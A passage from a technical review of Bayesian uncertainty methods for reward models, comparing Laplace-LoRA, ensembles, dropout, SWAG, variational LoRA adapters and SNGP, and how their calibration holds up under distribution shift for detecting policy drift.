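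The drawback of a pairwise model is the number of comparisons it can require. It suits reinforcement learning methods that sample a small group of responses to each prompt and use only how each one compares with the others. Eight responses make 28 pairs, but choosing the best of 12,500 by comparing every pair would take about 78 million comparisons per prompt. A tournament or a fixed reference response would need far fewer.

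Another remedy is to collect judgments of single responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels recording whether a response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds, and proves that these labels determine the level of the reward. The model needs the second threshold because it also learns how noisy each reward is, and preferences alone don't determine the overall scale of rewards and noise. The labels set the level from evidence, whereas centering sets it by convention. However, Xu and colleagues note that good ratings of single responses are scarcer than comparisons.

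For drift detection, an ordinary reward model can supply the uncertainty of a difference without any retraining. One takes the gradients of two responses to the same prompt, subtracts one from the other and uses the result in place of g:

s² = (g_A − g_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (g_A − g_B).

Response A would come from the current policy, and B, the reference, could come from the starting policy. Each reference response requires storing a few thousand features with a linear last layer, but about 6 million gradient values with Laplace-LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model also has to be able to score the reference reliably, because any uncertainty about B that A does not share widens the error bar and could be mistaken for drift.

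## Other approximations to the posterior

The Laplace approximation describes the neighborhood of one trained reward model, and its linearized error bar requires a gradient for every response. Most alternatives need no gradients at test time. They keep or draw k settings of the weights, θ₁ to θₖ, and use each one to score both a response A and a reference response B to the same prompt:

dⱼ = r(A; θⱼ) − r(B; θⱼ).

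The average of these differences estimates A's lead, and their standard deviation is the error bar. The same setting has to score both responses so that its arbitrary constant for the prompt cancels. A small k makes the error bar itself noisy. With five draws from a Gaussian, the standard deviation is typically off by about a third.

The two-feature reward model from the previous section shows how differently these methods can behave. The responses in its 100 comparisons differed in specificity but never in their use of tables. For the reward relative to a plain response at (0, 0), the Laplace approximation gave standard deviations of 0.22 at (1, 0), 3.0 at the table-filled (1, 3) and 0.87 at the very specific (4, 0).

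### Ensembles

Developers build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Large networks have many separate solutions with regions of high loss between them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that different seeds tend to reach different solutions. The reward models agree where the comparisons constrain them and may disagree elsewhere.

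In the two-feature model, no comparison produces a gradient for the weight on tables, so each ensemble member keeps its random initial value for that weight. If those values have a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's error bar on (1, 3) is about 3.0, as with Laplace. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 0.03. Ordinary weight decay would remove the disagreement by shrinking the weight to zero in every member. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each member toward its own random starting point, which preserves the disagreement. The initialization then acts as a prior, although developers usually choose it for other reasons.

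Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble approximates a posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg recount that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method, and that Wilson and Izmailov later described them as an average over several peaks of the posterior. Samplawski and colleagues write that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. That is too strong, because every member sits at a minimum of its loss, while most draws from a posterior do not. In the two-feature model, all members converge to the same weight on specificity, so the error bar on (1, 0) is zero rather than 0.22.

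One can get closer by pulling each member toward an independent draw from the prior, a method called anchoring. The data have a curvature of 20 along the specificity feature and the prior has a curvature of 1, so the anchor contributes only 1/21 of each member's weight. Its standard deviation across members is then 0.05, which is still too small. If every member also trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, the two sources of variance add up to

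1/441 + 20/441 = 1/21,

which is the Laplace variance. Real networks are not linear, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that anchored ensembles recover the exact posterior only under restrictive conditions.

The stronger argument for ensembles is that the Laplace posterior is also wrong if very different weights fit the data equally well. An ensemble can show that these solutions disagree, even if it gets the width around each one wrong. This helps a drift alarm's discrimination more than its calibration, because the ensemble's spread still has no fixed scale. *RewardUQ* multiplies the spread by an adjustable factor to form its intervals.

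Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so ensemble members often share parts of the network. In an ensemble of LoRA adapters, each member has its own matrices A and B on top of the same pretrained weights. LoRA starts B at zero, so all the adapters initially compute the same function, and any disagreement has to develop during training. *RewardUQ* also gives each adapter its own output head, which is another source of disagreement at the start of training.

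An ensemble of small heads takes even less compute, because the language model runs once per response and several small networks turn its features into rewards. But if those features barely distinguish a padded answer from an informative one, all the heads will tend to miss the difference. Five linear heads also differ from one another along at most four directions in feature space. With 4,096 features, that leaves at least 4,092 independent directions in which a change has no effect on the error bar.

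### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step, and developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time and scores each response k times with different random masks. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that one can interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference, with each mask selecting one setting of the weights. The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout.

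*RewardUQ* applies the method to a policy trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Such a policy π implies a reward,

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x),

where π₀ is the reference policy and λ is the KL weight used in training. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The dropout layer sits just before the layer that predicts words.

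The spread measures how much the reward depends on individual units, which is different from how well the comparisons constrained it. For a linear head with dropout rate δ on its features z, the variance is

s² = δ/(1 − δ) · Σ (θᵢzᵢ)².

With δ = 0.1 and the fitted weights of 0.95 and zero, (1, 0) and (1, 3) both get a standard deviation of 0.32. The tables add nothing because their weight is zero. The standard deviation would still be 0.32 if the same weights had been fitted to 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. Deep networks are harder to analyze, but the developer still fixes the dropout rate, which Gillis and Trappenberg point out controls both the strength of regularization and the size of the uncertainty.

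### SWAG

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights' path near the end of training. Developers adjust the learning rate so that the weights keep moving, save snapshots at intervals, and compute their mean and an approximate covariance. At test time they draw k sets of weights from this Gaussian. The method relies on the idea that the random choice of training examples makes the weights wander around a solution, and further where the loss is flat.

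This idea has a flaw that shows up in the two-feature model. The weight on tables never receives a gradient, so it has the same value in every snapshot and a variance of zero. Responses (1, 0) and (1, 3) therefore get the same error bar, even though the second is full of tables. In a deep network, few weights stay exactly constant, but gradients are also small in directions that the comparisons barely test, so training moves the weights slowly along them.

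The width also depends on training settings. For a small learning rate η and random batches of B comparisons, the variance of the weight on specificity settles near η/(2B). Matching the variance of 1/20 that the data alone imply would require η = B/10, but developers rarely choose a learning rate to match that variance. MultiSWAG combines SWAG Gaussians from several independent training runs, which adds disagreement between solutions but requires the additional runs.

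### Learning the distribution during fine-tuning

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions q over the weights and train q itself. They minimize

−E_q[log P(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ P(θ)),

where D is the set of comparisons and P(θ) is the prior. The first term is the average loss over weights drawn from q, so it penalizes noise that spoils the fit. The KL term penalizes departures from the prior and keeps the noise from disappearing. Minimizing the sum makes q as close to the posterior as its family allows, measured by KL(q ‖ posterior).

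*BLoB* (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to LoRA. Each entry of A gets its own Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation that are trained together. B remains an ordinary matrix that starts at zero. If B were random too, the product of the two matrices would fluctuate so much early in training that an impractical number of samples would be needed. Using the same B for every draw also halves the extra memory. At test time, Samplawski and colleagues average over ten draws.

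If the comparisons don't constrain an entry of A, the objective pushes its standard deviation up to the prior's. That is the right behavior for drift detection, but the standard deviations start near zero and have to grow during training. Wang and colleagues store the square root of each standard deviation because the values converge faster this way than with the usual parameterization. Stopping training too early could leave error bars that reflect the starting values.

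A cruder assumption is that the entries of A vary independently. Suppose feature two measures length, and that the winning response in the 100 comparisons is usually both more specific and longer, by one unit each. The data constrain only the sum of the two weights:

H = [[21, 20], [20, 21]].

For a padded answer that is one unit longer and no more specific, the full Gaussian gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.72, because the comparisons could not show which feature mattered. The best fit with independent Gaussians on the two weights gives 0.22. This approximation discards the uncertainty that would warn of a bias toward length. In BLoB, B mixes the entries of A, so the effect on the final reward is less direct, but the distribution still cannot represent this kind of trade-off between two entries of A.

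ScalaBL, the method of *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, has far fewer variances to learn. It inserts a random vector s between the two LoRA matrices, so the layer's weights become

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A,

and it learns a Gaussian over s alone. At rank 8 with 4,096 inputs, that means 8 variances per layer, compared with 32,768 in BLoB. Each entry of s makes one learned adjustment stronger or weaker. The spread therefore represents doubt about how much to apply the adjustments the adapter has learned, and leaves out doubt about adjustments it never learned. If none of them responds to tables, a table will not widen the error bar.

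*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both LoRA matrices, A and B, random but learns their distribution in a smaller space. Each has its own small inducing matrix, U. The method draws U, maps it through learned projections to the mean of the full LoRA matrix, and adds Gaussian noise. A normalizing flow, which is a learned invertible transformation, can give U a non-Gaussian distribution.

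A learned scale λ multiplies the added noise. The objective includes a penalty of ½(λ² − 1 − 2 log λ) for every entry of the LoRA matrices, which is zero at λ = 1 and about 1.8 nats at λ = 0.1. If λ went to zero and the distributions of U collapsed to single points, the method would reduce to ordinary LoRA. The penalty discourages this because it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. But λ is a single number that shrinks the noise in well-tested and untested directions alike, so only U and the learned covariance can make the uncertainty depend on direction.

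### Adding noise to a finished adapter

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from an ordinary trained adapter and looks for the largest amount of random noise that leaves its performance nearly unchanged. Developers measure performance on an anchor dataset, which can be the training set or a separate calibration set. If the dataset has no labels, they can use the original model's predictions instead.

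The method first factors B into U diag(s) Vᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular and s lists how strongly B acts along each. It moves Vᵀ into A and adds noise to row i of the result with standard deviation σ/sᵢ. Multiplying by B restores the factor sᵢ, so for a layer input a, the noise in the output is

σ U E a,

where E is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian values. A binary search then sets σ. Samplawski and colleagues search between 0.001 and 0.2 for the largest value that keeps the negative log-likelihood within 0.3 percent of its original level.

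The error bar measures sensitivity to noise of a tolerable size. The tolerance takes the place of a prior, and a larger tolerance gives wider error bars. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* notes that an overfitted adapter can usually accommodate a larger tolerance when the anchor is its own training data.

This method is crude because it uses the same σ in every direction. The noise in a layer's output depends on the input only through its length ‖a‖, and not on whether the training data contained anything similar. Adding such noise directly to both weights of the two-feature model makes the error bar 3.2 times as large on (1, 3) as on (1, 0), and four times as large on (4, 0) as on (1, 0), whatever σ the search finds. The very specific response, (4, 0), would look riskier than the one full of tables, (1, 3), which reverses the Laplace ranking.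 The comparisons do not shape the noise itself, but later layers of a real network can amplify it more for some responses than for others, so the method may still detect drift.

### A posterior based on distance

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses a single network and doesn't sample its weights. Liu, Lin and colleagues designed it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence instead depends on distance from the decision boundary, which for a comparison is where the two rewards are equal. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) treats the two distances as complementary. A pair of equally good responses can lie on the boundary and still resemble many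 training pairs.

SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs get similar outputs. It approximates this with m random features of the network's final representation h:

φ(h) = √(2/m) · cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W are drawn from a standard Gaussian, and those of b are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. For two inputs with representations h and h′, the product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is close to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 when the representations are identical and falls toward zero as they move apart. The output is φ(h)ᵀβ. Training adjusts β and the rest of the network but leaves W and b fixed.

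From there the method is a last-layer Laplace approximation with φ in place of the original features:

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ

s² = φᵀ H⁻¹ φ.

Developers can compute H in one pass over the data after training, or update it batch by batch in the final epoch by multiplying the old matrix by 1 − γ and adding γ times the batch's sum, for a small γ.

Xu and colleagues use SNGP in their pairwise reward model, where h represents a whole pair. Their uncertainty score is

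u = √(1 + κs²),

where κ is a scaling factor, and they divide the predicted reward difference by u. With κ = π/8, this is the same softening of the predicted preference that the Laplace approximation uses. A score near 1 means that the pair lies close to the training data.

Suppose that all 100 training pairs have the same representation, that each has p(1 − p) = 0.2 and that λ = 1. The variance of a new pair at distance t is then

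s² = 1 − (20/21) e^(−t²).

SNGP's standard deviation is 0.22 at distance zero from the training pairs, 0.81 at one and 0.99 at two, and it never exceeds 1. If the representation consists of the differences in specificity and tables, (1, 3) and (4, 0) both lie three units from the training pairs at (1, 0), so both get a standard deviation of 1.00. Unlike a linear head, SNGP does not extrapolate the value of specificity in a straight line.

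All this depends on distances in h being meaningful. A network trained only to predict preferences can discard differences that did not help it do so, and a strange response may then land on top of a familiar one. Spectral normalization is meant to prevent this. A modern network adds a correction to its input at each block, and if no correction can change by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1, then L blocks satisfy

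(1 − α)^L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^L ‖x − x′‖.

To enforce this, training rescales any weight matrix that can stretch its input by more than a set factor. But the lower bound becomes very weak in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and 32 blocks, it allows a distance to shrink by a factor of four billion. The theorem also does not directly cover Xu and colleagues' reward model, because they normalize only the output matrix in each transformer block, which does not bound the whole block.

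Liu and colleagues justify using distance by showing that if the correct labels outside the training domain could be anything, the safest prediction there is an even split between the options. But they assume that nothing the model has learned carries over, so SNGP would flag a pair of tables even if the reward model could rank them correctly.

### Uncertainty about the preference instead of the weights

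In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), the reward model receives between one and sixteen example comparisons alongside the responses to be judged. The examples indicate which standard to apply, such as whether to favor caution or helpfulness. The model leaves its weights fixed and instead represents uncertainty about z, the probability that response A beats response B under that standard.

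The model outputs two numbers for each response, a utility v and a confidence score c. It combines them into a Beta distribution over z, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with mean μ and concentration ν:

μ = σ(v_A − v_B)

ν = log(1 + e^(c_A)) + log(1 + e^(c_B)) + 1.

The mean is the usual Bradley-Terry probability. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), so a higher concentration ν means a narrower distribution. Training minimizes −E[log z] for recorded wins by A, plus a KL penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight w/N, where w is a constant and N is the number of examples, so more examples permit more confidence. Users can change the standard without retraining by supplying different examples.

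Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single comparison has a unique minimum at

ν = 2 + N/w and μ = (1 + N/w) / (2 + N/w).

With w = 1, one example gives a concentration of 3 and a mean of 0.67, and sixteen examples give a concentration of 18 and a mean of 0.94. These values depend on the number of examples, not on whether the responses resemble anything in the training data. A trained network may not reach this optimum on every input, but unlike a weight posterior, the objective does not directly push the network's confidence down as a policy drifts.

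### Training and scoring requirements

In the table below, k is the number of ensemble members or random draws, and Laplace-LoRA is included for comparison.

| Method | Extra training | Passes per response | Solutions explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | None; one calculation of curvature | One forward, one backward | One |
| Ensemble of full models | k complete runs in place of one | k | Several |
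| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | k adapter runs on a shared model | k | Several, from one pretrained model |
| Ensemble of small heads | k heads on a shared model | One, plus k through the heads | Several for the heads, one for the features |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if training already used dropout | k, or one plus k through the last layer | One |
| SWAG | A modified final phase of training | k | One; several with MultiSWAG |
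| BLoB | Same run, with a variance for each entry of A | k | One |
| ScalaBL | Same run, with a few variances per layer | k | One |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Same run, with inducing matrices and flows | k | Usually one, with a flexible shape |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | None; a search for the noise scale | k | One |
| SNGP | Modified run, plus a covariance calculation | One; one per pair in a pairwise model | One |
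| Variational in-context reward model | A run with example comparisons in the input | One, with a longer input | One; no weight posterior |

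## What happens to calibration when the data shift

All of these methods produce an error bar for a response unlike the training data, but it is useful only if it is still accurate for such responses. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which choose among a few fixed answers. A reward model comparing two responses is a classifier with two options, so the same measures apply to it.

### Four measures of a predicted probability

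Suppose a reward model compares 100 pairs of responses and assigns each choice a confidence, the probability that the response it prefers is better.

| Confidence | Comparisons | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 15 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

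ECE = 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points.

Real confidences rarely fall into three groups, so researchers first sort them into bins, often 15. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same score.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. The four wrong comparisons at 95 percent make up 4 percent of the example but contribute 18 percent of its NLL. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so a single mistake can add at most 2. Lower is better for both.

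AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct comparison has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The reward model in the example got 68 of the 100 comparisons right. The table compares it with a model that makes the same choices but always reports 68 percent confidence. The last row shows the original model after temperature scaling.

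| Confidence reported | ECE | NLL | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 or 95% | 7.0 points | 0.653 | 0.441 | 0.59 |
| Always 68% | 0 points | 0.627 | 0.435 | 0.50 |
| First row, with temperature scaling | 3.3 points | 0.616 | 0.426 | 0.59 |

A constant confidence of 68 percent scores better than the original confidences on ECE, NLL and the Brier score. Only AUROC shows that the constant can't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

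Temperature scaling divides every reward difference by one number, T:

P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T).

Developers choose the temperature T that minimizes NLL on held-out comparisons, which here is about 1.85. Any T above 1 moves all the probabilities toward 50 percent. Temperature scaling corrects much of the overconfidence, but it never changes which response wins or which of two comparisons has the higher confidence, so AUROC stays at 0.59 and an alarm that ranks comparisons by risk would not improve. This makes it a useful baseline for a weight posterior. If one number fitted on familiar data does as well as the posterior, the result doesn't show that the posterior can recognize unfamiliar data.

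### Testing the error bar itself

These measures test predicted probabilities, which can be right even when the epistemic variance behind them is wrong. In the two-feature reward model, the response full of tables had an error bar of 3.0 but the same 61 percent chance of winning as a response with a well-measured lead of 0.44. If responses full of tables do win 61 percent of the time, a model that gives them a lead of 0.44 with no uncertainty has an ECE of zero on them, even though their true leads may range from −5 to 7.

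A direct test checks how often the true reward difference falls within the error bars, using a gold reward model to supply the true differences in an experiment. For a Gaussian posterior, the 90 percent interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the predicted difference and should contain the true difference for 90 percent of pairs. If the error bars are half as wide as they should be, coverage drops to 59 percent. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) uses a related measure on weather forecasts, the ratio of the root mean squared error to the root mean predicted variance. This ratio should be close to 1, and it would be 2 if the error bars were half the proper width.

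Coverage errors can cancel out in an average. For example, intervals that are too wide on plain prose and too narrow on tables may still cover 90 percent of all pairs. Researchers should therefore check coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals, and at each stage of optimization.

If labelers always choose the response with the higher gold reward, the proxy cannot learn the gold reward's scale, because multiplying every gold reward by ten would leave the labels unchanged. Researchers would have to fit one conversion factor between the two rewards on held-out pairs from the starting policy and keep it fixed as the policy drifts. Refitting it at each stage would erase the miscalibration they want to measure.

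### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they describe as the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits, and corrupted photographs with noise, blur and other effects at five levels of severity. They also tested the methods on advertising records with scrambled features and on text from unfamiliar newsgroups. The methods included ordinary networks, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles.

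Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on unshifted data but fell behind under heavier corruption, where ensembles were usually the most reliable. Good calibration on the original test set did not reliably predict calibration after the shift. Variational inference looked promising on small image datasets but was hard to get working on larger ones.

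Temperature scaling can fail when the data shift because T stays fixed. Suppose that after scaling, a group of predictions has 80 percent confidence and 80 percent accuracy. Blurring the images then reduces accuracy to 60 percent. If the network's outputs are about as large as before, the same T still produces 80 percent confidence, and ECE rises from zero to 20 points. An ensemble may adjust if its members disagree about the blurred images, because disagreement can lower their average confidence.

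*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer image models lost less calibration under shift than older ones, especially those that did not use convolutions. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement, so the paper concluded that architecture matters a great deal. The 2019 ranking may therefore not apply to reward models, which usually start from a pretrained transformer. An ensemble of adapters on one pretrained model is also less diverse than an ensemble of networks trained separately from scratch.

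### Laplace-LoRA on nearby and distant questions

To study Laplace-LoRA under shift, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science, and then tested it on other datasets. For a small shift, they used ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which also contain school science questions. For a large shift, they used questions on computer science, engineering, law and health from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

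Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 16.1 to 6.4 points on OpenBookQA, from 22.2 to 8.8 on ARC-Challenge, and from 15.8 to 6.2 on ARC-Easy. On the four distant subjects, calibration error was 34 to 38 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 16 to 26 with Laplace-LoRA. Accuracy hardly changed. An ensemble of three adapters reduced calibration error much less, to between 30 and 33 points on the distant subjects.

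Laplace-LoRA lowered ECE by about 10 points on OpenBookQA and by between 10 and 18 points on the distant subjects. These improvements are large, but they do not show that the posterior detected the shift, because a method that made the model less confident everywhere could have produced much the same pattern. Yang and colleagues' main shift comparison also had no temperature-scaling baseline, though they included one on unshifted data and called it very competitive.

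The results look worse when measured by NLL. A model that assigned 25 percent to each of four answers would have an NLL of log 4, or 1.39. Laplace-LoRA scored 1.35 on computer science, but 1.58 on engineering, 1.50 on health and 1.74 on law, so its probabilities were worse than uniform ones on three of the four subjects.

The last-layer version, which needed less computation and applied the approximation only to the adapter weights in the output layer, barely helped. Its ECE was 30 to 40 points on the distant subjects, and on engineering it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. This matters for reward models because a Bayesian last layer is the easiest kind of posterior to add. The prior precision may explain part of the failure. Yang and colleagues set it by marginal likelihood. In a separate experiment where it was tuned on validation data, the last-layer version had an ECE of 5.4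 points on OpenBookQA, close to the full method's 3.5.

### Training the posterior from the start

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Bayesian-LoRA, which learns its distribution during fine-tuning. These are the ECEs in points that they report after training on OpenBookQA:

| Test questions | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
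| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 16.4 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 16.1 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Law | 22.7 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 16.5 |
| Health | 17.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

Laplace-LoRA was the best calibrated near the training data, and Bayesian-LoRA was the best on three of the four distant subjects. Lin and colleagues argue that post-hoc calibration learns a fixed rescaling that stops fitting when the data shift, whereas end-to-end training builds the uncertainty into the weights. This describes temperature scaling well, but Laplace-LoRA computes a separate error bar for each input instead of applying a fixed rescaling. BLoB also learns its distribution during fine-tuning, yet it did worse than Laplace-LoRA on engineering and law.

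Label smoothing could account for some of the difference. Lin and colleagues trained with it, replacing targets of 100 percent with lower ones, which directly discourages high confidence. They write that all methods shared the same settings. But their unshifted ECEs for Laplace-LoRA are identical to those Yang and colleagues published earlier, so those runs probably lacked the smoothing. Without a comparison in which every method uses it, we can't tell how much of the advantage on distant subjects comes from the posterior.

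Temperature scaling also did about as well as Laplace-LoRA on the distant subjects. It was 2 to 3 points behind on computer science and engineering and level or slightly ahead on law and health, but its results varied by about 5 points between runs. This weakens the case for using a Laplace posterior as a drift alarm, because its input-dependent error bars should have helped most far from the training data, yet calibration there was hardly better than with a single temperature for all inputs.

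### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski and colleagues argue that this style of test is weak because the pretrained model can already answer most of the questions. Alibaba's open 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about 91 percent on ARC-Challenge both before and after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning adds so little, a Bayesian adapter amounts to a compute-intensive way of recalibrating the original model.

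Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, adds tasks on which fine-tuning can still improve the model. In Circuit Logic, the model works out the output of a logical circuit from a diagram, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 39 to 84 percent. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model picks which of four formulas fits a plotted curve, and accuracy rose from 67 to 97 percent. The benchmark also uses SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. They ran the Bayesian methods alongside ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling, with four random seeds each.

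One experiment varied the number of training examples from Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options. With 160 examples, ordinary fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 26.4 points, compared with 12.6 for BLoB and 13.2 for temperature scaling. With 10,234 examples, the three figures were 5.3, 3.5 and 5.8, so the Bayesian methods had lost most of their advantage. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on about 90,000 comparisons, so a posterior may add little to a reward model's calibration on familiar responses. It could still help detect drift, which this experiment did not test because the Winogrande test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

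Circuit Logic problems can appear as diagrams or written formulas, so researchers can change the format without changing the logic. When the 8-billion-parameter model was tested on formulas instead of diagrams, its accuracy fell only from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, but its ECE rose from 2.7 to 11.9 points. ECE also rose from 5.5 to 15.4 points with Laplace-LoRA and from 3.2 to 11.1 with BLoB. The model was about as competent on the out-of-distribution formulas as on the diagrams, but its probabilities no longer matched its accuracy.

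The reverse shift was much harder. After training on formulas, most versions of the 4-billion-parameter model scored exactly 61.3 percent on diagrams. The 8-billion-parameter model had scored 38.7 percent before fine-tuning. The two scores add up to 100 percent, so each model was probably giving one answer to every question. ECE reached 26.6 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 23.8 for Laplace-LoRA and 21.4 for BLoB. Temperature scaling was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, at 29.3.

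Training-Free Bayesianization had an ECE of only 6.4 points on the same task, but its accuracy was 63.5 percent. Its NLL was 0.65, compared with 0.67 for always giving 61.3 percent to the more common answer. The method's ECE was therefore low because its confidence was low on nearly every question. The constant 68 percent illustrated the same weakness of ECE.

In the image test, Samplawski and colleagues trained on clean medical scans and added random noise to the test images. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 255, and the standard deviation of the noise increased from 1 to 128. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, they measured the average entropy of the predictions on misclassified images, which is greatest when the model assigns both answers equal probability. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model remained confident in its mistakes. It was much less confident with BLoB,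 ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

Lower confidence on mistakes is desirable, but this measure doesn't test whether a method can distinguish its errors from its correct answers, since a large T raises entropy on both. Testing that would require comparing the entropy of misclassified and correctly classified scans, or reporting AUROC. Even a good AUROC would not show that the weight posterior was responsible, because entropy mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

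Bayesian methods did better in active learning, in which the model helps select its own training examples. Training started with ten labeled SymbolicRegressionQA questions, and each round added ten more. The Bayesian methods selected questions on which different weight samples gave confident but conflicting answers, a criterion designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty. All of them except Laplace-LoRA achieved better NLL than the non-Bayesian baselines. This is some of the best evidence in the benchmark that disagreement between weight samples is informative, although it comes from very small training sets.

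### Laplace-LoRA's reversal on stronger models

Samplawski and colleagues found Laplace-LoRA inconsistent. Their ARC-Challenge results, with ECE in points, show how badly it can fail without any shift at all:

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60.1% | 36.3 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
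| 1.7 billion | 78.0% | 20.0 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| 4 billion | 88.7% | 10.0 | 2.6 | 31.9 |
| 8 billion | 91.2% | 7.9 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| 14 billion | 93.5% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 45.7 |

As the models grew, calibration improved with ordinary fine-tuning but became much worse with Laplace-LoRA. On the larger models, Laplace-LoRA's problem must be mainly underconfidence. Its 14-billion-parameter model was right 90 percent of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 10 of the 46 points of calibration error.

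The results do not necessarily contradict those of Yang and colleagues. Their Llama 2 model answered about 65 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, which makes it most like the smallest Qwen3 model, and Laplace-LoRA helped both models.

The curvature formula suggests a reason for the reversal. Samplawski and colleagues' training runs went through ARC-Challenge's 1,119 training questions about 18 times, and a strong model may end up almost certain of every training answer. The data then add almost nothing to the Hessian, and the posterior stays nearly as wide as the prior unless the prior precision rises to compensate. On OpenBookQA, which the runs went through only four times, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE with Laplace-LoRA was 7.1 points. This explanation fits the pattern, but the benchmark did not test it. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA's weak active-learning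 results come from a related problem, a poor curvature estimate based on too few examples. A reward model that had memorized its training comparisons could likewise set off a drift alarm on responses it judges well.

A model that is underconfident on familiar data can also seem robust to shift, because its calibration error can stay level or even fall as the data get harder. After training on OpenBookQA, the 14-billion-parameter model with Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 15.2 points on familiar questions and between 13.6 and 15.9 on five MMLU subjects. It was 95 percent accurate on the familiar questions, so most of its error there must have been underconfidence. Its accuracy fell to between 67 and 73 percent on four of the MMLU subjects, and if its confidence fell by less, some of that underconfidence would have disappeared.

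The same benchmark also complicates Lin and colleagues' finding that end-to-end training works better far from the training data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, BLoB was better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA on OpenBookQA and on biology, the MMLU subject with the highest accuracy. But Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling were both better calibrated than BLoB on computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the base model and the training settings, so one experiment is a weak guide to which posterior a reward model should use.

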